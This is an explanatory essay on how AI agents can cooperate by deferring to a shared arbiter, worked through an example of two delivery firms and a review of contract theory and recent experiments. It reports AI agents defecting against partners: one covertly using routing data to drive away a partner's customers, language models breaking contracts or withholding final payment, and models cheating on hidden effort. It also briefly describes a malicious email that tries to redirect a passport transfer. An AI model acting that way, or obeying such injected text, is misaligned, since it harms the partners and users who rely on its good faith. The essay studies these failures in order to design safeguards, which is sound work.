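# Deferring to a shared arbiter: how AI agents can cooperate when not every defection can be foreseen

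## The problem of defections nobody listed, and the proposal to follow a shared arbiter

An arbiter is a person, institution, program or AI model whose rulings two or more parties have agreed to follow. Merchants have used arbiters to settle disputes for centuries, and researchers who study cooperation between AI systems now ask whether software agents could use them too. Arbiters are most useful when agents work together for a long time on something complicated, because nobody can list in advance every way one partner might cheat the other. Agents that agree to follow an arbiter don't need such a list, because they can judge each doubtful act when it comes up, relying on the arbiter's ruling or on a good guess at what it would be.

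Suppose two parcel firms, Alder and Birch, merge their deliveries in one region for a year. They pool vans and depots, and each firm has an AI agent that plans routes, books drivers and deals with the other firm's agent. Their contract divides the fuel bill, sets delivery windows and compensation for lost parcels, and requires each side to share whatever data the route planner needs. In the fifth month, Alder's agent notices that addresses, parcel sizes and order frequency, taken together, show which customers bring Birch most of its money. No clause forbids the agent from passing their names to Alder's sales team, who would offer them a discount, or, less noticeably, from putting those customers at the end of the afternoon round, still inside the delivery window, until some of them blame Birch and look elsewhere.

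A confidentiality clause that barred passing data to outsiders would not cover this case, because Alder's agent passes them none. A clause against using routing data for sales would stop the discount but not the late deliveries. The firms could add a clause against those too, and against each later trick, but only after somebody had used it. The agent's use of the customer data is an example of an unforeseen defection, a way of gaining at a partner's expense that no party had thought of when the agreement was made.

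### Promises that work when the options are clear

Game theorists usually study cheating through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Mutual defection is still the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

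The usual solution is for a player to commit beforehand to a course of action, so that going back on it becomes impossible or not worthwhile. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver in busy traffic who may make room for another driver trying to cross several lanes, but only if the other driver commits to moving on and not staying in the first driver's lane. AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, mentions subagents that must follow auditable instructions. Caspar Oesterheld, in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), described a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program, check whether it looks cooperative, and cooperate or defect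 accordingly.

Some games have several equilibria, and the players then have to settle on the same one. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because it stands out when they are trying to match each other's choice. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station.

In the traffic case and in the game between programs, everybody can name the relevant acts. The car, for example, either clears the lane or stays in it. "I will do X if you do Y" makes sense there because X and Y refer to specific acts.

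### Why a longer list does not help

In the delivery network, Y would have to be something like "do none of the things on this list". Alder's agent exploits the routing data without doing any of them, so it has kept to the letter of the agreement. If Birch's agent is equally literal, the promise that Birch accepted for its own protection now requires it to keep doing X, which includes sharing the data that Alder is using against Birch.

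Better enforcement does not solve this problem. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, designed a system in which a program called the Airlock carries out an agent's action only if the agent attaches a machine-checkable proof that the action respects the contract. They proved that the contract's clauses then hold at every instant, even if the agent is hostile. They also point out that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that has the wrong terms. An Airlock around the delivery network would allow the late-afternoon schedule, because the agent could correctly prove that every parcel arrives inside its window.

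AI agents also seem disinclined to add missing clauses to their contracts unprompted. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had three language models, in every pairing, negotiate catering contracts for eleven simulated weeks of price swings, spoilage and lost deliveries. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. The models left out clauses for contingencies unless the prompt encouraged them, and the clauses they added when prompted did little to make the contracts more complete. Any caterer could have thought of these clauses, such as ones for substituting one dish for another or carrying a shortfall over to the next week, and unforeseen defections are by definition harder to cover.

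In the same experiment, however, the contracts scored 93.8% on Sajja and colleagues' measure of completeness even without contingency clauses. The simulated world contains little besides payments, orders, production and deliveries, so a short agreement covers most of it. A short agreement would cover less for Alder and Birch, because their agents also handle data, schedules and staff, and can combine these in ways nobody has tried.

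Disputes often arise for reasons other than how the rules are written. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (2026) examined contested bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on future events. How clearly a bet's rules were written was a poor predictor of whether it would be disputed. Disputes tended to come from changing evidence, inconsistent reports and late official confirmation, which more careful drafting could not have prevented.

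The firms could instead try a broad clause, such as "neither side shall take unfair advantage of the other". That would cover the customer data and later defections that nobody listed. But Alder's and Birch's agents will interpret "unfair" differently, and somebody has to decide which interpretation counts.

### Ngo's proposal

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sketched a way to avoid having to list every defection in a short, informal post on the forum LessWrong. Each agent agrees to follow the advice of some person Z if the other agent does too. Both agents should trust Z to be highly moral, neutral and competent. Ngo called the idea vague and speculative. The post is a few paragraphs long and has no formal model, so it is best read as a suggestion about what kind of promise agents should look for.

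The arbiter doesn't have to judge an act until it comes up. Suppose the two firms had named a retired transport regulator as their Z. When they signed, neither the agents nor the regulator had thought about what routing data might reveal. That does no harm, because nobody needs her opinion until the fifth month, when the concrete question is whether Alder's agent may use this data to push these customers to the end of the round. She would advise against it. The agreement covers this act because the parties agreed on who would judge their acts, without specifying the acts in advance.

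Nor does the regulator have to be there. Ngo notes that the agents can simply model what Z will say. Alder's agent would ask itself how the regulator would answer and act on the result, without a phone call and without telling Birch what it had found. (Vladimir Nesov, another writer on the forum, has described a similar adjudicator that agents defer to from a distance.)

If Z is absent, the agents need a way to settle on the same one. Alder and Birch can negotiate over candidates, but agents that can exchange few or no messages must each guess whom the other will pick. Z must then be a clear focal point, even if someone less obvious would give better advice. Ngo gives the example of two agents who follow the same religion, for whom its central figure is the natural choice. Updateless decision theory is roughly the view that an agent should act on the policy it would have chosen before learning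 its own situation. Ngo treats it as a special case of choosing a Z, and suggests that symmetric promises of this kind avoid commitment races, in which each agent hurries to bind itself first so that the others must adapt.

Z can also be a group. Two agents of different religions could follow whatever compromise the central figures of those religions would have reached. Similarly, Alder and Birch could each name an expert and follow what the two experts would agree on, which might be easier than finding one person both firms trust.

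A year of routing and staffing has no clean "cooperate" and "defect", but anybody can name the options "follow Z's advice" and "ignore Z's advice". Under the proposal, agents can again make conditional promises by referring to these two options. But an agent that would gain by cheating its partner would usually also gain by ignoring Z when Z tells it not to cheat, so the agents still face a prisoner's dilemma, with following Z in place of cooperating.

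### Three forms of arbiter

Ngo writes of advice and modeling, but the same kind of promise can rest on arrangements that give the arbiter a larger part.

The most familiar kind of arbiter hears the case. Birch complains, both firms present their evidence, and the arbiter rules, much as commercial arbitrators do under arbitration law. Language models can already do some of this work. In the Polymarket study, models with controlled access to public information came close to matching the final outcomes of disputes that holders of a digital token had settled by vote.

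Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested a model as judge in a game. Two players cross a board of colored squares, using up a chip of the matching color for each move. On many boards, a player needs chips that only the other holds. The players first negotiate over who will supply the chips for which squares. In one version, a judge model reads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the proposed move falls under the agreement. If it does, the chip changes hands. In another version, the judge model turns the agreement into a structured contract at the start, and the game executes it automatically. On boards where each player depended on the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with the automatic contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the judge.

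The judge's rulings were probably not the cause of that poor result. Wyse and colleagues report that their judge was highly accurate and that both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. The players with a natural-language contract made about half as many further trades, and they nearly always cited the contract when they turned one down. Wyse and colleagues also caution that automatic contracts may do less well in volatile settings where nobody can foresee every outcome, which are the settings that matter here.

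The judge in the experiment was asked only whether the agreement covered a given move. If Alder and Birch asked it about the customer data, the correct answer would be that the agreement does not mention it. Such a judge can interpret a list more flexibly than a program can, but it is still limited to what the list covers. To catch an unforeseen defection, an arbiter must be allowed to consider whether an act is fair to the partner, regardless of what the parties wrote down.

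In game theory, a mediator goes further and acts for the parties, rather than only proposing a settlement as in everyday use. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, follows Monderer and Tennenholtz in defining a mediator as a third party to whom players can delegate their decisions. The mediator sees who has delegated and chooses those players' actions accordingly. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Nobody then loses by delegating, and two players who have both delegated have no reason to pull out.

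In *CoopEval* the mediator's full plan is public, so the players know in advance what it would do in any scenario. This is easy to arrange when a game has two options. A mediator for the delivery network would need a plan that relies on judgment because, as with the contract, nobody could list every case in advance. It would also control only what the firms handed over to it. If it ran the route planner, Alder's agent could no longer push Birch's customers to the end of the day, but Alder's sales team could still call those customers.

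Ngo mainly had in mind the modeled advisor, where each agent works out for itself what the arbiter would say, without consulting it. This requires no messages or waiting, and a firm need not reveal its affairs to a stranger. But it leaves no ruling on record, so if Birch later suspects that Alder's agent ignored the regulator's likely advice, the two firms have only their own opinions of what she would have said.

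### What any form needs

Whichever form the parties choose, both must pick the same arbiter and obey it, the arbiter must recognize the defection, and neither party may control the arbiter.

Agreeing on a description of the arbiter doesn't guarantee that both agents will follow the same one. If both firms settle on "a neutral logistics expert" but their agents imagine different experts, each agent can faithfully follow its own expert and still appear to the other to be defecting.

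Recognizing a defection takes information as well as judgment. Birch sees only that certain parcels arrived at five o'clock, which the contract allows, so it may never complain, in which case an arbiter who waits for complaints will not hear of the matter. A modeled advisor has the advantage of working with everything Alder's agent knows, including why the parcels were late. The drawback is that the agent doing the modeling stands to gain from a lenient answer.

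Of the conditions, obedience has the most direct evidence, and it is not encouraging. In a second experiment, Sajja and colleagues gave language models ready-made catering contracts to perform with partners programmed to comply for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. Making the contracts easier to satisfy did not reduce the rate. Instructing the models not to defect, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered it to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but often reduced profit considerably. The high rates occurred under default instructions, which told the models to maximize their own utility and did not ask them to keep their word. An agent that breaks explicit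 terms under those instructions has no obvious reason to follow an arbiter's advice.

Ciliberto and colleagues offer a partial safeguard against control of the arbiter. When a clause calls for a judgment that no formula can give, the parties appoint an "expert" at signing, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that allows only hotels the expert rates at 7 out of 10 or better. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the expert rates it 5. When the agent asks again, the system returns the recorded 5. Neither side can replace the expert partway through or keep asking until it gives a different rating. But the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, so a hotel owner can still try to raise the rating by improving those.

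## Deciding whether an arbiter is needed

An arbiter costs money, takes time and sometimes gets a case wrong. Alder and Birch should appoint one only if the gaps in their contract would hurt them more than these drawbacks, and only if an outsider can help with the gaps. Economists have studied such gaps since the 1980s, and call an agreement that leaves some situations without instructions an incomplete contract. Whether an arbiter can help depends largely on why the instructions are missing.

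### Three reasons for a gap

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives three main reasons why contracts stay incomplete. The parties may fail to foresee an event or be unable to describe it in advance. They may foresee it but find the clause too expensive to write. Or the event may be unverifiable, meaning that a court or other enforcer cannot establish afterwards whether it happened.

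An arbiter can deal with unforeseen events as they come up, and it also saves drafting costs. Suppose the firms can imagine 500 quarrels, each with a 1% chance of arising during the year. Their lawyers would have to write 500 clauses, while an arbiter would settle about five cases.

Unverifiable events are harder for an arbiter to handle. Suppose everybody at the depot knows that Alder's loaders throw Birch's parcels about, but the scanners record careful and careless loading identically, and some parcels always break. The arbiter would have the same scans and breakages to go on as a court, and could only guess whether the loaders had been careless. It would fine careful loaders as often as careless ones, so nobody would have a reason to take more care.

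However, what counts as unverifiable depends on what the arbiter is allowed to see. A court that has only the delivery times cannot tell why certain customers moved to the end of the afternoon round, but an arbiter with access to the planning agent's logs might be able to. The firms should therefore agree on what an arbiter could look at before concluding that one would be useless.

Some gaps are deliberate. One cause listed in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) is that parties may leave even verifiable terms vague to keep some discretion. If Alder and Birch both want that discretion, an arbiter would take away something they value.

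### Writing the contract in payoffs instead

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that rational parties shouldn't be troubled by events they cannot describe, because they care only about their payoffs. If they can forecast how likely each combination of payoffs is, they can write a contract about payoffs and leave the physical details blank. The contract might list "option 1" and "option 2" and state what each party gains from each. When the time comes, the parties match the options to real actions.

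The argument was aimed at a common assumption in economic models, that people cannot describe the future but can calculate the expected value of every investment in it. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, also discusses this tension between assuming rationality and assuming transaction costs, such as the cost of foreseeing and describing events. The combination is at least coherent, since *Unforeseen Contingencies* presents a model in which agents can compute their expected payoffs, but the right way to share a risk depends on so many details that no contract can describe it even approximately.

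A contract in payoffs works only if the parties report their payoffs truthfully. Maskin describes a mechanism that makes them do so, and it fits a side project of the two firms. Alder will develop a sorting device for Birch, but neither firm can say at signing what it will look like. Alder spends money on research that raises the device's value to Birch, and Birch spends money on a component that lowers Alder's production cost. By the delivery date both firms know the value and the cost, but no court can verify either.

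1. Birch announces the value and Alder announces the cost.
2. Alder may challenge Birch's figure. If it does, Birch pays Alder a fine and chooses between two deals that Alder has put together so that an honest Birch would prefer the first. If Birch chooses the second, the challenge succeeds and that deal goes ahead. If Birch chooses the first, that deal goes ahead and Alder pays a fine twice as large for a false accusation.
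3. If Alder makes no challenge, Birch may challenge Alder's figure in the same way.
4. If nobody makes a challenge, Birch buys the device for the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant that the firms fixed at signing.

Suppose the device is worth 100 to Birch and costs Alder 30, and the constant is −70. The price is then 60. Birch could try to lower it to 20 by announcing a value of 60. Alder would then challenge the announcement and let Birch choose between buying the device for 80 and not trading. A buyer who valued the device at 60 would lose 20 by buying at 80, but Birch would gain 20, so it would buy and reveal that it had lied. Knowing this, Birch announces the true value.

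The price also gives both firms the right incentive to invest. After subtracting its cost, Alder keeps the value plus the constant, so it receives all the extra value its research creates. Birch in effect pays Alder's cost, so it receives every saving from the component. The court only has to enforce payments and deliveries, and nobody has to judge what was fair.

### Where the argument fails

A false accuser's fine has to go to an outsider. If Birch received it, Birch would choose the first deal even after lying, to collect the fine. But when the fine falls due, the two firms would rather split the money than give it away, and once Birch expects a share, the mechanism stops working. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give contractual incompleteness a rigorous foundation. Maskin explains that it relies on the parties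 being unable to avoid renegotiating when both would gain. Under that assumption, with enough possible states of the world, the parties do no better with a mechanism than with no contract.

Maskin responds by replacing the fine with a gamble. After a failed challenge, a coin toss decides whether Alder pays Birch a large sum or receives the same sum from Birch. Birch gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. The gamble deters Alder if Alder is risk-averse, meaning that it dislikes uncertainty for its own sake. A company that makes thousands of small deals through software has little reason to be risk-averse about any one of them, so the gamble may not deter it. But software could make renegotiation harder, for example by paying the original fine as soon as the challenge fails.

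Maskin and Tirole also need a condition called welfare neutrality, which says roughly that the best contract treats two situations alike if they differ only in ways that do not affect what the parties want from then on. Suppose Birch's customers get late deliveries one week because drivers have flu, and another week because Alder's agent scheduled them late on purpose. Birch's losses may be the same in both weeks, but the firms would want compensation only in the second. The cause matters because it is evidence of what Alder's agent did, and a contract written purely in payoffs ignores it. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that their condition fails in the standard model of an employer who pays for results because results are evidence of effort.

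They also assume that both parties learn afterwards what state of the world came about. This fits the delivery network even less, because Birch may never notice a scheme of Alder's, and then it cannot challenge Alder over it.

Maskin concedes that it may be unrealistic to expect real people to foresee their payoffs. Maskin and Tirole also assume that the parties share the same beliefs about the future, and only conjecture that the result holds without this assumption. Alder's agent may already suspect what the routing data could reveal while Birch's agent has never considered it. The two would then assign very different probabilities to the same losses.

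The argument is persuasive for disputes like the one over the sorting device, where both sides know afterwards what something was worth and can bind themselves to a procedure. The firms don't need an arbiter's judgment in such cases. But a procedure of this kind gives them much less protection against a partner who cheats in secret.

### What no arbiter can repair

Research on AI also uses the theory of incomplete contracts. Huang and colleagues cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who in 2019 drew on law and economics to understand AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Ciliberto and colleagues cite the same work for their warning about enforcing the wrong terms.

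Huang and colleagues prove that no set of rules, however clever, can prevent every loss. Any set of rules groups some different situations together, and the same rule must apply to all of them even when the best action differs. In the delivery contract, for example, "arrived within its window" covers both a parcel delayed by traffic and one that Alder's agent delayed on purpose.

Their theorem assumes what they call strict incontractibility, which means that under any rules the designer may choose, there is some chance of a situation in which the best joint outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, so at least one self-interested agent would depart from it. The agents' expected total payoff therefore falls short of the best possible one, by an amount that Huang and colleagues call the cooperation gap. The gap is at least as large as the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest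 loss from any outcome short of the best. If that probability is 1% and that loss is 5, the gap is at least 0.05.

The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. An appendix is more informative. It gives conditions under which the assumption holds, such as when a defection leaves exactly the same evidence as honest conduct, or when the rules cap fines and rewards below what a defector gains. In either case, a self-interested agent defects.

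An arbiter is one more set of rules in this sense, so the theorem applies to it if it has no more information than the contract uses or if its fines are too small. But an arbiter who can read the planning logs can tell the traffic delay from the deliberate one, so the rule can treat them differently. Huang and colleagues first wrote that "no realistic mechanism" could eliminate the loss. The abstract of the ICML version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* changed this to "no common mechanism", which is safer wording because the result depends on what information the mechanism has and how heavily it can punish.

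Huang and colleagues also tested five language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with a hidden choice between high and low effort added to each move. The models negotiated contracts that a program enforced. Models told to maximize their own payoff cooperated in 82% of the prisoner's dilemmas but reached the best joint outcome in only about 40%. The program could enforce cooperation but could not detect effort, so the models cheated on effort.

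### What an arbiter is worth to Alder and Birch

A small model shows when an arbiter is worth using. Suppose a year of honest cooperation is worth 10 to each agent and going alone is worth 7. During the year, each agent has a 50% chance of getting an opportunity to defect that the contract doesn't mention. An agent that takes it gains 4, and the other agent loses 12.

Without an arbiter, each agent takes any opening it meets. Each therefore expects 10, plus 2 from its own openings, minus 6 from the other's, for a total of 6. That is less than the 7 each would get without the venture, so the firms never start it, although both would gain from it if their agents were honest.

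Now add an arbiter who orders an agent to pay a fine P to the other. It fines an agent that took the opening with probability a, and an agent that left the opening alone with probability f. Taking the opening yields 4 − aP, and leaving it alone yields −fP. The agent therefore refrains when

(a − f) × P ≥ 4.

Suppose the fine is 6 and the arbiter has a 10% chance of fining an innocent agent. An arbiter who catches 80% of defectors is good enough, because defecting raises an agent's expected fine by 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If the arbiter catches only 75%, the increase is 0.65 × 6 = 3.9, which is too little, and both agents would still take their openings. The fines they paid each other would cancel out on average, leaving each with an expected 6, so the venture would again not start. Raising the fine to 6.2 would make the weaker arbiter sufficient.

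Both of Huang and colleagues' conditions appear in this inequality. If a defection looks just like honest conduct, a equals f and no fine is large enough to deter it. If the contract caps the fine at 3, even an arbiter who never errs cannot deter a defection that gains 4.

When the arbiter deters both agents, each expects 10, since mistaken fines also cancel out. The arbiter is then worth up to 3 to each agent before its fee, depending on how often openings occur. If each agent meets an opening with probability q, the venture without an arbiter is worth 10 − 8q to each, which is more than going alone when q is below 0.375.

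| Chance that each agent meets an opening | Value of the venture to each agent without an arbiter | Best choice without an arbiter | Most that an arbiter can add for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | Start the venture | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | Start the venture | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | Go alone, for 7 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | Go alone, for 7 | 3.0 |

The probability a must account for every step before a defector is fined, including the victim noticing the defection. Suppose the arbiter convicts 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, but Birch brings only half of all cases to it. Then a is 0.45 and f is 0.05, so a fine of 6 no longer deters defection, and the firms would need a fine of 10.

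Large fines encourage baseless complaints, because the money goes to the accuser. With a fine of 10 and an error rate of 10%, a baseless complaint earns the accuser 1 on average. Maskin's mechanism penalizes failed challenges for a similar reason. Here, a charge of 1.2 for each failed complaint would be enough to make baseless complaints unprofitable, since the accuser would pay it nine times out of ten, or 1.08 on average.

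The model favors arbiters by assuming that the agents will follow the ruling and pay. Even a mediator that acts for the players makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because universal defection also remains an equilibrium in *CoopEval*'s analysis.

### Putting more of the agreement into checked clauses

The firms can also reduce the number of openings for defection. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock, which requires a proof for every action, is useful for everything the firms can state precisely.

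The firms state what must remain true, and the agent has to show that each step keeps it true, so the firms don't have to predict every harmful action. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate. When a malicious email contains an instruction to send the passport to another address, the Airlock blocks the transfer, even though nobody foresaw that email when writing the contract.

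A clause that names the permitted recipients therefore stops some unforeseen defections. If Alder and Birch agreed that customer data may go only to the route planner, Alder's agent could not pass names to the sales team for any purpose. The clause would not stop the late-afternoon schedule, because it allows the route planner to receive the data. If such clauses cut the chance of an opening from 0.5 to 0.25, the venture would be worth 8 to each agent without an arbiter, and an arbiter could add only 2.

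The proofs also depend on accurate descriptions of what the agent's tools do. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the system for one agent under one contract, but the delivery network has two agents that each need protection from the other.

### Retaliating, with and without an arbiter

Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can often manage without an arbiter. Under tit-for-tat, each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, so a player who cheats loses the partner's cooperation in the next round. Alder and Birch could support this with programs that detect cheating, such as one that compares delivery times for Birch's best customers with everyone else's.

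Tit-for-tat runs into trouble when the partners disagree about what happened. Suppose Alder's agent sends its weekly data, but the upload fails without an error message and Birch receives nothing. Birch's agent responds by withholding its own data. Alder's agent believes it cooperated, so it sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. More forgiving versions can recover from such mistakes, but only if the mistakes are rare.

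A strategy called arbitration tit-for-tat deals with this case. Both players start in good standing. A player who sees an unjustified defection asks a third party whether it happened. If the third party confirms it, the defector falls into bad standing; if not, the accuser does. In the next round, the player in bad standing must cooperate while the other withholds cooperation, and then both are in good standing again. In the upload example, Birch holds back its data for one week while Alder sends its own, and the dispute is over. If the third party wrongly decides that the data arrived, the roles are reversed, but the dispute still ends after a week. The strategy works without fines as long as both players accept the verdict.

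Evolutionary theorists tested arbitration tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses c, and the partner gains b. Sometimes a player who means to cooperate defects by mistake and doesn't know it, but the partner sees what really happened. The theorists calculated whether a player with another strategy could do better against a partner who uses arbitration tit-for-tat. They tried players who always defect, always cooperate, cheat occasionally or never call the third party, and players who use well-known forgiving strategies.

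A moderately accurate third party is enough. A correct verdict saves the accuser the cost c of cooperating in the next round, and a wrong one makes it lose the benefit b. When accidental defections are rare, calling the third party is worthwhile if its accuracy is above roughly b/(b + c), which is 75% when the benefit is three times the cost. When they are common, the accuracy has to be around 80% to make deliberate defection unprofitable, and 90% is enough even if half of all attempts to cooperate fail. Deciding by coin toss never works, because the verdict has to depend on what the players did.

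A fee for each call to the arbiter makes little difference if it is a tenth of the cost of cooperating. If it is half that cost, players are tempted to ignore defections, and the arbiter must be right nearly 90% of the time for calling it to be worthwhile. If the arbiter is moderately biased, the players it tends to rule against often still do better by cooperating than by leaving the relationship.

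These results do not cover every possible rival strategy. Also, in the model, both players know which act counts as cooperation, so they can disagree only about whether it took place. When Alder's agent schedules Birch's customers late, the firms may agree on every fact and still dispute whether it was a defection, so their arbiter would have to be reliable on that question too. For failed uploads and missing vans, though, retaliation alone is enough if the partners nearly always see the same events, and they need an arbiter if they often don't. If both firms agree to accept one detector's output as final, they have already appointed a simple arbiter.

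An experiment with language models also suggests that the procedure should be simple. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds while saboteurs joined in waves. Agents could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Honest agents did best with a mediator that carried out trades for those who delegated to it, gaining 29% more in total than with communication alone. The agents made 8,330 trades under mediation but only 2,717 under contracts, which took several steps to propose, sign and carry out. With paid punishments or complaints after the fact, each wave of saboteurs did lasting damage, because the honest agents' costs grew with the number of cheats. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the ranking could change if the experiment were repeated. Everybody also knew about this kind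 of defection in advance, which makes it easier for a mediator to prevent than anything Alder's agent might invent.

### Using agents that care about the partner

The firms might not need an arbiter if their agents took each other's losses into account. Huang and colleagues model such an agent as one that maximizes its own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff. In the delivery example, taking an opening gains the agent 4 but reduces the total by 8, so an agent with λ above 0.5 would not take it, even if nobody could detect the defection.

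In the games with hidden effort, models told to maximize the group's payoff reached the best joint outcome almost every time, even without a contract. Models given no instruction either way reached it in 9% of prisoner's dilemmas when they had no contract, and in 89% after negotiating an unenforced contract. If Alder's and Birch's agents behave like that by default, a frank conversation at the start might achieve much of what an arbiter would.

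However, a company has an obvious reason to tell its agent to put the company first, and models told to do so ignored the same unenforced contracts in most games. By default, four of the five models made choices that fitted a λ at or near zero in simpler games without contracts or hidden effort. Huang and colleagues also note that one selfish agent can exploit a group of prosocial ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes prosocial prompting as a remedy that helps when model providers and users choose to deploy it. Birch can prompt its own agent this way, but it usually can't check whether Alder has done the same.

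### A test for deciding

The firms can work through the decision in order, and stop as soon as an answer settles it.

1. Estimate what the venture is worth if both agents take every opening they are likely to meet. If that is nearly as much as honest cooperation would bring, start without an arbiter.
2. Write checked clauses for whatever the firms can state precisely, preferably as lists of what is allowed, and estimate again.
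3. For the openings that remain, ask whether both sides would know afterwards what happened. If they would, and they expect to go on dealing with each other, retaliation may be enough. For disputes over value, so may a contract in payoffs.
4. If they would not, ask whether an outsider with the access that both firms are willing to grant could tell a defection from an accident. If it could not, an arbiter will not help, and the firms should shrink the venture or drop it.
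5. Check that (a − f) × P exceeds the gain from a typical opening for some fine that both firms can afford, and that the arbiter costs less than it adds.

The firms can estimate a and f by staging cases, some with a hidden scheme and some without. With twenty staged schemes, a measured catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, far too wide to distinguish it from 75%. The firms would therefore be safer setting the fine higher than their estimates require. At a fine of 10, an arbiter who wrongly fines 10% of the innocent has to catch only half of the defectors.

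Firms that wrongly decided against an arbiter will probably notice the mistake in their agents' behavior. Each side describes its own hostile acts as retaliation for the other's. The agents begin to share only what the contract strictly requires, and the firms add a clause to the contract after every incident. The most costly mistake is turning down a venture for fear of being cheated, which is harder to notice because it produces no quarrels. To find it, firms would have to review the deals they declined and count how many they rejected for lack of trust even though the price was acceptable.

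The firms can use an arbiter's caseload to judge whether they need it. If it receives no cases and defections are rare, it may be unnecessary, or its presence may be deterring them. The firms can check by suspending it for a low-stakes part of the work, such as a single depot, and seeing whether defections increase. If most of its cases concern points that the contract already settles, a checked clause would be cheaper. If it upholds complaints about staged schemes no more often than complaints about staged accidents, it isn't telling the two apart, so its fines deter nobody and it isn't worth paying for.

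## Choosing an arbiter when the parties can negotiate

Once Alder and Birch have decided that an arbiter is worthwhile, they have to agree on one. Their agents can exchange as many messages as they like, so they can compare candidates, test them and bargain instead of settling for whichever candidate is most obvious to both. They should do this before signing, while neither firm knows which side of a dispute it will be on. By the fifth month, Alder would want an arbiter who reads contracts literally, and Birch would oppose that choice.

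### What to look for

The arbiter has to understand the subject. In the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey*, Nazzini and Macedo Moreira (2024) asked people who work with dispute boards, the panels that handle construction disputes, which qualifications contracts most often require. Experience with construction contracts came first, then experience in the relevant sector, then impartiality and independence. Experience is only indirect evidence of good judgment, but Alder and Birch can test candidates more directly by giving them all the same staged cases and comparing their answers.

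The arbiter should also have no stake in the outcome. California requires neutral arbitrators to disclose anything that could make an informed person reasonably doubt their impartiality, according to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). In Nazzini and Macedo Moreira's survey, users who suspected a board member of bias most often cited the member's relationship with the other party or its representatives. The firms should therefore ask candidates who has appointed and paid them before, including whether either firm's lawyers or parent company has done so. For an AI arbiter, they should ask who built it and whether either firm's agent runs on the same model.

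If both agents can predict the arbiter's rulings, they can avoid most disputes without consulting it. To test a candidate's predictability, each firm can privately write down how it expects the candidate to rule on ten sample cases, then compare its guesses with the candidate's answers. A tally of past wins and losses is a poorer guide. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* (2013) examines how showing litigants an arbitrator's past decisions affects both the litigants' choice and the arbitrator's incentives. An arbitrator who knows that future clients will see the tally might try to rule for each side equally often. Past rulings with their reasons are more useful, if the firms can get them.

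Speed matters more to the delivery network than to most construction projects. A dispute board commonly takes 76 to 90 days to deal with a dispute, which is about a quarter of the firms' year together. The firms should ask each candidate how many cases are already waiting and put a deadline in the appointment.

The firms can compare an arbiter's fees with its value to them, which depends mainly on how often their agents are likely to have chances to defect. In construction, dispute board members most commonly charge between $201 and $300 an hour, and a board usually adds at most half a percent to the project's cost.

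### Four ways to select one

The simplest procedure is for the two firms to each propose a few candidates, discuss them, and appoint anyone both accept. This often fails because being proposed by one firm makes a candidate suspect to the other. A program could help by taking a sealed list of acceptable names from each firm and revealing only the names on both lists.

The firms can also ask an arbitration agency for a list of arbitrators. Each firm then strikes some names and ranks the rest, or the firms take turns striking names until one is left.

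Under a third procedure, Alder appoints one arbitrator, Birch appoints another, and these two choose a neutral chair. The panel decides by majority vote. Each firm then has somebody on the panel who will make sure the others understand its position. But the firms pay three people, and if the two appointees always disagree, the chair decides alone.

Finally, the contract can name an institution that will appoint the arbiter. This prevents a deadlock over the choice, but the firms give up their say in it and depend on the institution's standards. Of the institutions in Nazzini and Macedo Moreira's survey, 62% kept a list of board members, and three quarters of those required no continuing training. Firms may also be unable to remove an appointee they dislike. The institutions reported four challenges to board members in six years and upheld none.

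The procedures work well in sequence. Alder and Birch could allow two weeks to agree on a name, then use a list, and let an institution appoint an arbiter if either firm fails to return its list on time.

### How striking works and how to game it

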